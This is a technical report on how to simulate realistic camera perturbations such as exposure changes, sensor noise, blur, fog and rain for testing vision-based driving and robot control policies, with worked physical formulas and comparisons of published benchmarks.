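# Realistic perturbations of sensor images for testing vision-based control agents

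## What a sensor-image perturbation test does, and what makes it realistic

In some cars, drones and robot arms, a neural network turns camera images into steering angles or joint movements. The cameras have to work in rain and at dusk, with worn sensors and dirty glass. A perturbation test is an easy way to check how the network responds to such conditions. A tester alters the network's input images to imitate a condition and records how the output changes. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) did this for driving networks, automatically generating imitations of rain, fog and changed lighting. How much such a test reveals about real rain depends on how well the altered images represent it.

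### One image through the loop

Suppose a car uses one forward camera to stay in its motorway lane. It is travelling at 20 metres per second, parallel to the lane, with its centre 30 centimetres left of the middle. Facts like these make up the *state*, the true situation of the agent and its surroundings. The agent has no direct access to the state, only an *observation*, here a single camera image in which the left lane marking appears slightly too close. The *policy*, the function that turns observations into actions, maps this image to a slight right turn, and the car moves back towards the middle.

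Now a tester darkens the image before it reaches the network. This is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to the observation that is made for a test and leaves the true state at that moment unchanged. The car is still 30 centimetres off centre. Suppose the network responds to the darker image with a slight left turn, so that the car points one degree left of the lane's direction. It then drifts left by about 35 centimetres every second. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8, its wheels reach the marking in a little over a second and a half. As the car drifts, each new camera image shows the road from farther left, a position the car would not have reached with clean images.

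The *severity* of the perturbation is how much the tester darkens the image. Many benchmarks put it on an arbitrary scale. *RobustNav* (2021), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoor scenes, grades its low-light condition from 1 to 5, and others use a scale from 0 to 1. Physical units, such as visibility in metres, are harder to obtain but can be compared with actual weather.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar reversal of a steering command. It tested networks built on DAVE-2, a design from the chip maker Nvidia that maps road images to steering angles. For one image the network correctly chose left, but for a slightly darker copy it chose right. The caption describes the car crashing into the guardrail, but that crash is inferred from the one wrong output. The network did not drive a car in the test. The images came from a public set of recordings, each with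 the human driver's steering angle at that moment.

This was an *open-loop test*, in which the agent's output has no effect on the next image. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent's actions change the state and so the next image, as in the motorway example. Open-loop tests are quick and can establish whether an output changes, but they are poor at showing whether the change matters. The agent may correct a single wrong command at the next frame, or a bias too small to notice in any one frame may carry the car out of its lane. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a programme that evaluates policies on real robot arms, includes an open-loop check. It takes an input from a typical run, alters the images by hand, and reports that the outputs of vision-language-action models (large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions) largely match the originals. That is encouraging,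 but it is a proof of concept on one input, and the remaining differences could add up over a full run.

### The formal picture

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this arrangement into mathematics as the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states s, actions a, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state s′, and a reward R at each step. The policy π(a | s) chooses actions from the true state. Zhang and colleagues insert a function ν between the world and the policy, so that the policy receives ν(s) while the world moves on from s. For a fixed policy and a fixed ν, the value of a state (the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ) is

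```
V(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]
```

The perturbation ν acts only inside the policy. The transition rule and the reward use the true state s. In the motorway example, darkening the image changes the policy's steering command, which then moves the car from its real position.

In this scheme, ν returns another state, such as a wrong GPS coordinate. Perturbing a camera image takes one more step, and *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it for simulated control tasks. The simulator renders a clean frame o from the hidden state, and an operator D turns it into x = D(o; ι, ξ), where ι is the severity from 0 to 1 and ξ contains the random details, such as the position of each snowflake. The policy receives x, while the simulated physics and the reward stay the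 same. Fang and colleagues object to the usual image-recognition benchmarks because those benchmarks score each picture separately and don't measure how an error in one observation changes the action and then the next view.

An image perturbation leaves the environment itself unchanged. Real rain spots the lens and makes the road slippery, but ν covers only the spots, while the slipperiness belongs in p. *RobustNav* separates these into visual corruptions and dynamics corruptions. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies a further case, in which an attacker rearranges the environment and the agent observes it accurately. A car that passes a test with rain added to its images has therefore shown only that it can handle the appearance of rain on a dry road.

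Zhang and colleagues test the worst case. They restrict ν(s) to a permitted set B(s), for example all readings within a sensor's error bounds, and look for the member of the set that reduces the agent's reward most. In their three-state toy problem, a policy that is optimal with true observations earns no reward once the adversary swaps the states' labels, while a policy that acts at random earns as much as before. For cameras, the worst-case approach means searching for small pixel changes that do great damage. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) found minor modifications that made a steering classifier output any class the attacker chose. In a network that predicts the steering angle itself, they raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 69.

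A test of realistic conditions differs from a worst-case search mainly in how the tester picks the alteration. A worst-case search uses the network itself to find alterations that make it fail. Fog does not depend on the network's weights, so a tester imitating fog sets the alteration from the properties of fog and then measures the result. Realistic alterations are also usually larger. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a visible amount and lies far outside the small sets that worst-case studies search. Passing one test is thus weak evidence about the other.

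*DeepXplore* falls between the two. Pei and colleagues allowed only changes that imitate lighting, adding or subtracting the same amount from every pixel, but used the networks' gradients to choose the direction. Starting from 2,000 recorded road images, they obtained, for each of three steering networks, between 1,720 and 1,930 altered images on which the networks disagreed. Those counts measure how often a deliberate search finds a disagreement, not how often the networks fail in dim light.

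### What the altered image stands for

Testers use perturbations to imitate three sorts of trouble, and it pays to settle which one is in play before choosing an alteration.

One source of realistic perturbations is sensor imprecision, such as noise, poor focus, an aged chip, or a camera that has shifted on its mount. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out that a physical system usually cannot observe the quality of its own sensors, so wear and miscalibration reach the agent as unexplained noise. They also simulate sensors that stick at one value or drop out for a while, which, for a camera, would mean a frozen or black image.

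Another perturbation is contamination of the lens or its cover, which engineers call *soiling*. Soiling may be opaque, like mud and dust, or transparent, like water and ice. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for indoor navigation, simulates soiling with random blobs laid over the image and, more crudely, with a black disc in the centre of the frame.

Environmental factors that the agent does not measure, such as fog, falling rain, low sun and darkness, also affect the image. The missing measurement matters because a car with a rain sensor can slow down when the sensor detects rain, whereas a car with only a camera has to detect the rain from an image that the rain has degraded.

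Published groupings differ slightly. *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (2025) sorts camera perturbations into environmental interference, lens effects, sensor noise and processing after capture, and counts spatter on the lens as environmental interference. For testing, it is more useful to group perturbations by where they physically arise, because that determines how the image must behave over time. Mud on the lens stays at the same pixels while the road moves behind it. Fog hides far objects more than near ones, and electronic noise changes with every frame.

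### A working definition of realism

In this report, a perturbation is realistic if some physical situation within the system's operating conditions would produce the perturbed image sequence for the same true state. *Operating conditions* are the places, weather, light, speeds and equipment that the system's makers intend it to handle. An image, set of images or sequence that doesn't meet this definition is an *impossible observation*.

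Each part of the definition excludes something. Heavy snow is physically possible, but a warehouse robot will not meet it. Lens flare is common, but it is unrealistic when the only light source is behind the camera, so the image has to fit the true state at that moment. The word "sequence" matters most for agents that act over time. Fang and colleagues switch at random among rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression, with each lasting five decisions on average, and draw a new blur direction for every frame. Many of the frames are realistic on their own, but it is hard to think of a drive or a flight that would produce the whole series. Every earlier method they tested did worse under switching than under one fixed corruption, one of them by 16%, so some of the measured loss comes from the switching and would not occur in steady rain.

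People easily confuse two other standards with this one. The looser standard is that the image looks natural to a person. People tolerate fog with the wrong depth, and they may reject a genuine fault, such as a black frame, because it looks like a mistake in the test. The stricter standard comes from Pei and colleagues, who wrote that generated images "should be physically producible by a camera". Some of their own methods didn't meet it. They used tiny black rectangles for dirt, but real dirt on a lens seldom has straight edges. Uniform darkening is also a problem because rooms and roads at night contain lamps, so *NavTrust* uses an uneven darkening mask indoors.

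The other standard is that the alteration harms the agent as much as the real condition would. Developers care about this harm, but matching it does not by itself make an image realistic. A tester could tune plain pixel noise until a car left its lane exactly as often as in real rain, and the match would be an accident of that network. Retraining the network to ignore noise would improve its test score but might not improve its driving in rain. Equal harm is still a useful check on a perturbation that already has a physical basis. The working definition is also limited, because it establishes that a situation can occur but not how often it does.

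On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

### What counts as failure

A tester needs to know what the agent should have done in order to count its failures. Pei and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing several networks. If one turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks make.

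The correct action often stays the same under a perturbation, since a little noise or a speck of dust doesn't move the lane or the car. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a study of vision-language-action models, limits its definition of visual perturbations to those that preserve the meaning of the task. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) call a perturbation behavioural if an expert would act differently under it, and merely visual if only the image changes. They class lighting, blur and contrast as merely visual, which seems right for an arm picking up a carrot from a table.

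When fog or other bad weather is added to the images, a fast-moving car should steer as before but often needs to slow down, because poor visibility shortens the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that hold a lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input, requires the system to adapt its speed to inclement weather. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed it selects for the current conditions. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the regulation's threshold for an imminent collision, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 77 metres to stop. If fog cuts reliable detection to 50 metres, the car should travel no faster than about 80 km/h, even if it brakes without delay.

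If a perturbation is severe enough, no speed is right. The same regulation lists inclement weather and missing lane markings among the events that require the system to hand control back to the driver. If the driver fails to respond, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which may end in a stop. The system must also continuously check its own detection range. An agent that hands over control when mud covers the whole lens has responded correctly.

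A test that always expects the original action scores these cases wrongly. It fails the car that slows from 100 to 75 km/h in fog, because the output differs from the clean-image output, and gives a perfect consistency score to the car that holds 100 km/h. With the muddy lens, it counts the handover as an error and a confident steering command based on almost no information as robustness. A developer who trains an agent against these scores will teach it to disregard fog.

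Closed-loop testing does not solve this problem by itself. Fang and colleagues leave the reward unchanged under all seven degradations, which is reasonable because their simulated figures have nothing to run into. A driving test that did the same and rewarded distance covered would penalise caution in the same way. The tester has to write down the expected response for each severity before the run. For the car in fog, the response could be to stay in lane throughout, slow to whatever speed the remaining detection range allows, and ask the driver to take over once that range is too short for any speed the road permits.

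## How cameras produce brightness changes, noise and blur

A camera turns light into an image in a series of steps. Each fault or difficult condition enters at one step, and the later steps change how it appears in the image. For example, amplification and colour correction alter the noise from a dim scene before the image reaches the policy, so this noise looks different from noise that a tester adds to the finished image.

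### From light to finished image

The lens focuses light from the scene onto the sensor. The size of the lens opening and the exposure time (how long the sensor collects light) determine how much light arrives. Each pixel converts the photons it catches into electrons, and at read-out the electronics amplify that charge and turn it into a number. These numbers make up the raw image and are linear, so twice the light gives twice the value, until the pixel is full and the value stops rising.

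An *image signal processor* then makes the picture that a person or a policy receives. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue, so the processor fills in the other two colours. It usually smooths away some noise too. It corrects the white balance by multiplying the colour channels by different amounts, so that a white wall looks white under yellowish lamps. It then applies a tone curve that brightens the dark and middle values. Finally, it rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels and often compresses the file.

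Most robustness tests start from that finished picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* with 15 synthetic alterations, each at five severities, now widely known as the *common corruptions*. They designed them to test image classifiers and named a real-world cause for most of them. Apart from snow, frost and fog, the corruptions correspond to the steps of a camera as follows.

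| Step | Perturbation that belongs there | Closest common corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Poor focus | Defocus blur |
| Exposure | Too much or too little light, motion blur | Brightness, motion blur, zoom blur |
| Photon count | Shot noise | Shot noise |
| Read-out | Read noise, dead pixels, fixed patterns | Gaussian noise, impulse noise |
| White balance | Colour cast | None |
| Tone curve | Contrast too flat or too steep | Contrast |
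| Compression and transmission | Blocky detail, wrong bits | JPEG, pixelation, impulse noise |

The table has no row for two perturbations in the set, frosted-glass blur and elastic distortion. Frosted-glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which happens only if the camera looks through a frosted pane. Elastic distortion stretches small regions of the picture in a way that no ordinary camera does.

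Some recent benchmarks apply their corruptions to raw sensor data instead of processed images. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) covers lighting, weather, blur, noise and sensor damage, but omits white-balance errors because they arise later, in the camera's image processor.

### Brightness

The difference between raw and finished values matters most for brightness. Many cameras and screens use the standard sRGB curve, which turns a linear value x between 0 and 1 into

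```
y = 12.92 · x                    if x ≤ 0.0031308
y = 1.055 · x^(1/2.4) − 0.055    otherwise
```

Suppose a grey road surface has a linear value of 0.25, which the curve turns into about 0.54. Doubling the exposure doubles the linear value to 0.5 and raises the finished value to about 0.74, a gain of 0.20. A dark tyre goes from 0.02 to 0.04, and its finished value rises from 0.15 to 0.22, a gain of only 0.07. A pale van at 0.6 should go to 1.2, but the pixel is full at 1, so it clips to pure white. Everything else on the van that was brighter than 0.5 also clips, and any lettering in those tones disappears.

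Adding a constant to the finished image does not reproduce a change of exposure, which multiplies brightness and so leaves black pixels black. If the tester adds 0.20 everywhere, the road has the right brightness, but the tyre rises to 0.35 and a completely black pixel turns dark grey.

The brightness corruption in the common set has this fault in a slightly different form. YAMLE, a code library that contains an adapted copy of the set, describes each colour by hue, saturation and value (the largest of the three colour channels) and adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value. At the top severity, black becomes mid-grey. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate this corruption with changes in daylight, but it only brightens the image, and nothing else in the set simulates the darkening at dusk. The contrast corruption doesn't do so because it pulls every pixel towards the average colour of the image,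 which makes black objects greyer.

The proper way to darken an image is to invert the tone curve, scale down the linear values and reapply the curve. This still gives wrong values where the original has clipped. For example, a street lamp four times as bright as the sensor can record has a recorded value of 1. Halving that value gives grey, but a real camera at half exposure would still record white. Avoiding this error requires raw data with headroom or a simulator that keeps the full range of light.

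Even a correctly simulated change of exposure is often a poor imitation of dusk, because cameras compensate for falling light. If the light drops to a quarter, automatic exposure can quadruple the exposure time, which preserves the brightness but smears moving objects over four times the distance. Alternatively, the camera can keep the exposure short and amplify the signal four times, which also amplifies the noise. A video camera running at 30 frames per second cannot expose for longer than 33 milliseconds, so as the light keeps falling it has to amplify, and the image darkens noticeably only when amplification reaches its limit. A plain brightness shift better imitates a camera whose exposure control is stuck, or the moment after a car leaves a tunnel, before the exposure adjusts.

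*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a collection of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures on a monitor, taken with real changes in room light and camera settings instead of digital ones. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) lists the camera settings, which combine three exposure times from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, three lens openings, and three values of ISO, the camera's amplification setting, from 250 to 16,000. Going from 1/4 second at ISO 250 to 1/60 second at ISO 2,000 makes the picture about half as bright, but the sensor collects only a fifteenth of the light, so the picture is noisier. A software brightness change could reproduce the halving but not the extra noise. The photographs have almost no motion blur, even at long exposures, because the pictures on the monitor are still.

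### Noise

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a variance of N, the usual result for independent random arrivals. This is *shot noise*, and it would be there even in a perfect sensor. The read-out electronics add *read noise*, with a standard deviation of r electrons that doesn't depend on the light. The two are independent, so their variances add:

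```
variance = N + r²
signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)
```

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a well-lit pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise of √10,025, or about 100 electrons, and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. A dim pixel with 100 electrons has noise of √125, or about 11 electrons, and a ratio of about 9. The dim pixel has less noise, but the noise is a far larger share of its signal.

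The Gaussian noise in most benchmarks has the same strength across the whole image, while a camera's noise varies with brightness. Suppose that white corresponds to 10,000 electrons and the processor does no smoothing. After the sRGB curve, the camera's noise is about 1 level out of 255 in a white patch and about 2 levels in a patch of 100 electrons. If the light falls by a factor of 100 and the camera amplifies the signal to compensate, white corresponds to 100 electrons and has noise of about 12 levels, while a patch a tenth as bright has about 25.

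The Gaussian noise in YAMLE's copy of the common set has a standard deviation of 20 levels at the mildest setting and 97 at the strongest, and it is the same in sky and shadow. Even the mildest setting therefore resembles a camera in very poor light, but with too much noise in the highlights. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025), which tests object detectors under water, uses gentler noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. That noise is also uniform, although light falls off quickly under water and shadows there should be much noisier than the rest of the image.

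The set's shot noise does depend on the signal. Its code treats white as 60 photons at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5, draws a random photon count for each pixel and scales the count back to a pixel value. This is the right kind of randomness, but the code applies it to finished pixel values, after the tone curve has lifted the shadows, when it should come before the curve. The code also leaves out read noise, which matters most when photons are few.

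*A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) compares adding noise to raw values with adding it to the finished image. Its method converts a clean finished image back to linear raw values, adds shot and read noise, and runs the processing forward again. The resulting noise varies clearly with the signal, unlike noise added straight to the finished image. The backward step is the weak point because many different raw images could have produced the same finished one, so the method samples plausible camera settings instead of recovering the true ones.

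Even with the right formula, its constants still have to be chosen. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) calibrates both parts of the noise from measured camera profiles and uses the ISO value as a proxy for the noise level. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-part formula in two simulated robot benchmarks, with different constants in each. Both sets of constants imply a read noise of about 8 electrons. However, white is 2,500 electrons in one benchmark and 40,000 in the other, so the signal-to-noise ratio in a white patch is about 50 in the first and 200 in the second. Both are plausible for a real camera, so a robot's makers would have to measure their own camera to know which applies.

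### Dead pixels, fixed patterns and compression

Shot noise and most read noise change with every frame, but other read-out faults affect the same pixels each time. A dead pixel gives the same value whatever the light. In *fixed-pattern noise*, some pixels or columns always read slightly high or low, often more so when the sensor is warm. To imitate either fault, a tester generates the pattern once for each camera and keeps it for the whole run.

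Impulse noise, the nearest common corruption, sets random values to black or full brightness, affecting 3% of them at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to bit errors. *RoHOI* (2025), a benchmark for recognising how people handle objects, attributes the closely related salt-and-pepper noise to sensor malfunction or transmission errors. Transmission errors appear in new places in each frame, while a damaged sensor has the same dead pixels in every frame. A policy that combines several frames can therefore average out transmission errors but not dead pixels.

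Results in robot tests also depend on which perturbations are used. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, altered the images given to vision-language-action models with Gaussian noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour jitter, rotation and shifts. They also tested BYOVLA, an existing method that finds image regions to which the policy is too sensitive and paints over them. It improved performance by 22.3% with dead pixels and 7.3% with Gaussian noise, but by only 4.0% on average over all the visual perturbations. Testing with dead pixels alone would have greatly overstated its average benefit.

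JPEG compression, the last step, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each, so strong compression leaves visible block edges. The common set uses quality settings from 25 down to 7 on a scale that goes up to 100, which is much harsher than most cameras use. Many robots process images on board and never compress them this way. Compression matters more for a drone that sends video to a remote computer, but applying JPEG compression to each frame separately does not imitate the way transmitted video degrades. Video formats store mainly the changes between frames, so one lost packet can smear part of the picture until the next complete frame arrives.

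### Blur

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of blur that look alike in a single picture. Defocus comes from the lens, motion blur from movement during the exposure, and smoothing from the image processor. They warn that a detector that handles synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail under defocus or motion blur.

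In a defocused image, each point of the scene spreads into a small disc. With the lens focused at distance z₀, a point at distance z makes a disc whose diameter in pixels is roughly

```
diameter = F · A · | 1/z − 1/z₀ |
```

where F is the focal length in pixels and A the width of the lens opening. Take a camera with F = 1,000 and an opening of 2 millimetres, focused far away. An object half a metre off spreads over 1,000 × 0.002 × 2 = 4 pixels, and one at 20 metres over a tenth of a pixel. Defocus thus depends on distance. A robot arm's wrist camera may blur the cup it is about to grasp while the far wall stays sharp.

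The common set's defocus blur applies the same blur disc across the whole image. This is a poor fit for the wrist camera, but it suits a driving camera whose lens has slipped out of focus, because most of what that camera sees is far away and blurs about equally.

Motion blur follows from the agent's own movement. If a camera turns at ω radians per second and the exposure lasts t seconds, it turns through an angle of ω · t while the shutter is open. A point near the centre of the image moves by about F pixels for each radian, so the streak is

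```
length = F · ω · t = 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 pixels
```

for a turn of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. If automatic exposure quadruples the time at dusk, the streak grows to 20 pixels. When the camera stops turning, this blur vanishes.

When a car drives straight ahead, the image from its forward-facing camera blurs outwards from the centre. A point r pixels from the centre moves by about r · d / z pixels, where d is the distance travelled during the exposure and z is the distance to the object. A car at 20 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in a 10-millisecond exposure. A signpost 300 pixels from the centre then smears over 6 pixels if it is 10 metres ahead, but over less than one pixel if it is 100 metres ahead.

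The common set has a version of each pattern. Its motion blur, in YAMLE's rewritten code, picks a random direction within 45 degrees of one axis for each image, whereas a turning car would blur every frame of the bend sideways. Its zoom blur averages enlarged copies of the image, up to 10% larger at severity 1. For the car above, an object would have to be about two metres from the lens to grow by 10% within one exposure, but the corruption applies that enlargement to the whole scene.

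In a closed-loop test, blur should depend on the agent's current speeds, so that a drone can get sharper images by turning more slowly. With random blur, slowing down doesn't sharpen the images, and a drone hovering in still air may receive a heavily streaked one. If a robot arm has one camera on its wrist and another on a stand, a fast movement should blur the whole wrist image but only the moving arm in the stand camera's image.

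Blur also has to be applied in linear light. Suppose a headlamp is 20 times brighter than the sensor can record and its light spreads evenly over 5 pixels. Each pixel still receives four times the light it can record, so the camera produces a white streak. Blurring the finished image spreads the maximum recorded value of 1 over the 5 pixels and produces a dull grey streak. At night, when exposures are longest, the white streaks are among the most conspicuous things in the picture.

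### How much the choice changes test results

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct measurements for control policies. They varied exposure, noise, colour, tone curve and number of brightness levels one at a time while holding the scene, the task and the robot's state fixed. They worked mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. Exposure had the largest effect. Mild noise did little harm once they had restored the brightness, but success fell quickly from moderate noise onward. Reducing the number of brightness levels had little effect until very few were left, and vision-language-action models stayed stable with only eight levels per colour.

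They also varied the simulated light before forming the raw image. The table gives the success rate of one policy, PI-0.5, over 2,000 runs at each light level. In one column the camera processing is fixed, and in the other it adapts to the light.

| Light relative to normal | Fixed processing | Adaptive processing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/45 to 1/16 | 4% | 39% |
| 1/16 to 1/6 | 60% | 89% |
| About normal | 97% | 96% |
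| 3 to 8 times | 76% | 82% |
| 64 to 256 times | 22% | 67% |

From the first column alone, a tester would conclude that the policy can't work in very dim light, but the second column shows that it sometimes can. The gap was even wider in tests with a real two-armed robot. In a dim room, the same kind of policy never succeeded with fixed processing but succeeded in 66.5% of attempts with adaptive processing. In normal light, the rates were 76.5% and 75%, respectively. Liu and colleagues trained the adaptive processor on the policy's errors, and it merges six frames to reduce noise, so success rates with a normal auto-exposure camera would probably fall between the two columns. The low-light figures for LIBERO also rely on raw images that they reconstructed from finished ones, which loses highlights.

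Colour shifts, which the common set omits, greatly reduced the success of some policies but barely affected others. A moderate shift of the white point cut the success rate of Qwen3-OFT, a vision-language-action model, from 98% to 16%, but PI-0.5 lost less than one percentage point. For a policy that also predicts future video, the effect depended on the direction of the shift. Eight shifts of equal size gave success rates between 0.05% and 90%, with cooler colours doing more harm than warmer ones. An average over the eight would not show how well the robot would work under any particular lamp.

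Testing with one kind of alteration can't replace testing with the others, and research on image classifiers supports this. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compared 40 alterations in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* and found that blurs and lighting changes fall into separate groups, and that robustness to one group is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

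Corruptions at the same severity level can change an image by very different amounts. Becker and colleagues measured how much each common corruption changes the pixel values of 5,000 photographs. At severity 3, Gaussian noise produces a mean squared error about twelve times that of JPEG compression. The steps between levels are also uneven within a single corruption, and colour saturation, an extra corruption outside the main 15, changes the image less at severity 3 than at severity 2. They also found that two widely used programs both offer a "Gaussian blur" with severities from 1 to 5, but the levels don't match. Pixel error is only a rough measure of harm to a policy, but these differences are enough to show that "severity 3" is not a common unit.

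Using physical units avoids much of this, provided the tester also gives the resolution. Suppose the camera's image is 1,120 pixels wide and the policy receives a copy shrunk to 224 pixels wide. The 5-pixel streak from the turning camera shrinks to one pixel, and independent noise falls to about a fifth because each new pixel averages 25 old ones. YAMLE's mildest motion blur smears a 224-pixel image about as much as a 10-pixel streak would. The same camera would need to turn ten times as fast or expose for a tenth of a second to produce that much blur.

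## How fog, rain and dirt on the lens change an image

Fog, rain and dirt act on light before it enters the lens. A tester can add noise to an image without knowing what it shows, but simulating fog requires each object's distance from the camera, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Simulating dust requires the distance between the dirty glass and the lens, because it affects the mark each speck leaves. An ordinary photograph records neither distance, so the tester has to get both from another source.

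### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of its path to the camera, which dims the object. They also scatter daylight into the camera from all sides, which adds a pale veil. The standard model combines the two effects:

```
I = J · t + A · (1 − t)
t = exp(−β · d)
```

Here I is the brightness of a pixel in fog, J its brightness in clear air, and A the brightness of the fog itself, usually close to that of the sky at the horizon. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It depends on the distance d in metres and on the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

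Meteorologists define visibility as the distance d at which the transmittance t = exp(−βd) falls to 5%. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is roughly 3/β. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this relation to grade synthetic fog by visibility. Its five fog densities range from 600 metres (β = 0.005) to 50 metres (β = 0.06).

If the visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03, and the transmission t is 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.17 at 60 metres. The veil adds the same amount to two neighbouring pixels at the same distance, so the difference between them is multiplied by t. A car 20 metres ahead therefore keeps 55% of its contrast, and one 60 metres ahead keeps 17%.

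A uniform grey overlay reduces the contrast of both cars by the same proportion. If the tester adjusts it until the near car looks right, the far car also keeps 55% of its contrast, as it would in fog with a visibility of 300 metres. The overlay is therefore least accurate at the distances where a fast car has to detect an obstacle in time to stop. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, likewise object that the common corruptions in general alter the image without regard to the shape of the scene.

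The fog equation describes light, so it should be applied to linear values, before the camera's tone curve. Suppose a dark tyre with a linear value of 0.02 is seen at 60 metres against fog with a linear value of 0.8. Applying the equation to the linear values leaves the tyre 0.07 darker than the fog in the finished image, while applying it after the tone curve leaves the tyre 0.12 darker and much easier to see. The processing steps that Sakaridis and colleagues list do not include undoing the tone curve.

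The model also uses a single fog density and a single value of A for the whole image. Real fog is denser in some places than in others. At night A varies strongly across the image, because headlamps light up the fog in front of the car and street lamps have bright halos. The equation with a single A therefore works only by day.

Even by day, many clear photographs are poor starting points for adding fog. Real fog softens the sharp shadows on a sunny street, but in a photograph they remain visible after a tester adds the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues started from 3,475 finely labelled pictures in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They kept only the 550 that had an overcast sky and in which their software had correctly taken the value of A from the sky.

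### Finding the distance to every pixel

Cityscapes pictures come in stereo pairs, and an object's shift between the left and right pictures gives its distance. Stereo matching leaves some distances missing and others badly wrong, so Sakaridis and colleagues divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface. If a patch had enough reliable distances, they fitted a plane to them; otherwise they used the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter aligned changes in the fog with visible edges, so that a pole did not have a rim of fog belonging to the building behind it.

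They checked the result by training on it. They took a network that had learned *semantic segmentation* (labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on) from clear pictures, trained it further on 498 synthetic foggy pictures, and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. Filling the holes with the nearest known distance instead gave 36.2%, so better distances helped a little. The training schedule mattered more. When the size of the training steps stayed constant instead of shrinking, every version of the fog left the network below 34.9%.

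Such a gain is evidence that the synthetic fog shares useful features with real fog, but it does not show that a network fails equally often in synthetic and real fog of the same density. Testing that requires images with measured visibility, and about half of the 101 photographs came from the web.

In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) created 25,000 foggy scenes entirely in software instead of starting from real photographs. Training on these scenes gave better results on real fog than earlier approaches, and combining them with the earlier data improved results further. Computer-generated scenes also have an advantage in closed-loop tests, because the simulator can apply the fog equation using the known distance to every surface instead of an estimate.

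For ordinary photographs, Kar and colleagues estimate distances with MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. MiDaS gives relative distances, so the fog thickens with distance, but its visibility can't be stated in metres. The severity levels don't specify a visibility either, because Kar and colleagues set each level so that the altered pictures are, on average, as similar to the originals as pictures with the common corruptions are at that level.

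*3D Common Corruptions* has 20 alterations and uses distance for much more than fog. To imitate motion blur, the software turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path, and merges the views. Near objects therefore smear more than far ones, as they do with a real moving camera. The virtual camera also uncovers areas missing from the original picture, which a second network fills in.

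Six of the 20 image changes in Kar and colleagues' set alter the viewpoint or the objects in view, for example by hiding a fridge behind a plant. For an agent these represent a different state, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here. Kar and colleagues report that the weaknesses their set exposes correlate well with those exposed by photorealistic computer graphics. Both kinds of image are synthetic, so this is weaker support than the small test on real fog.

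### Rain

Rain affects a camera image in several ways at once, but many testers draw only the streaks. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019) instead computed the appearance of rain from its physics in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*. The table compares the effects included in a plain streak overlay with those in the physical renderer.

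| Part of rain | Effect on the image | Streak overlay | Physical renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant drops | Pale veil that thickens with distance | No | Yes |
| Nearby falling drops | Thin streaks | Yes | Yes |
| Drops on the glass | Blurred, distorted patches | No | No |
| Wet road | Reflections of lamps, vehicles and sky | No | No |
| Spray from tyres | White cloud behind moving vehicles | No | No |
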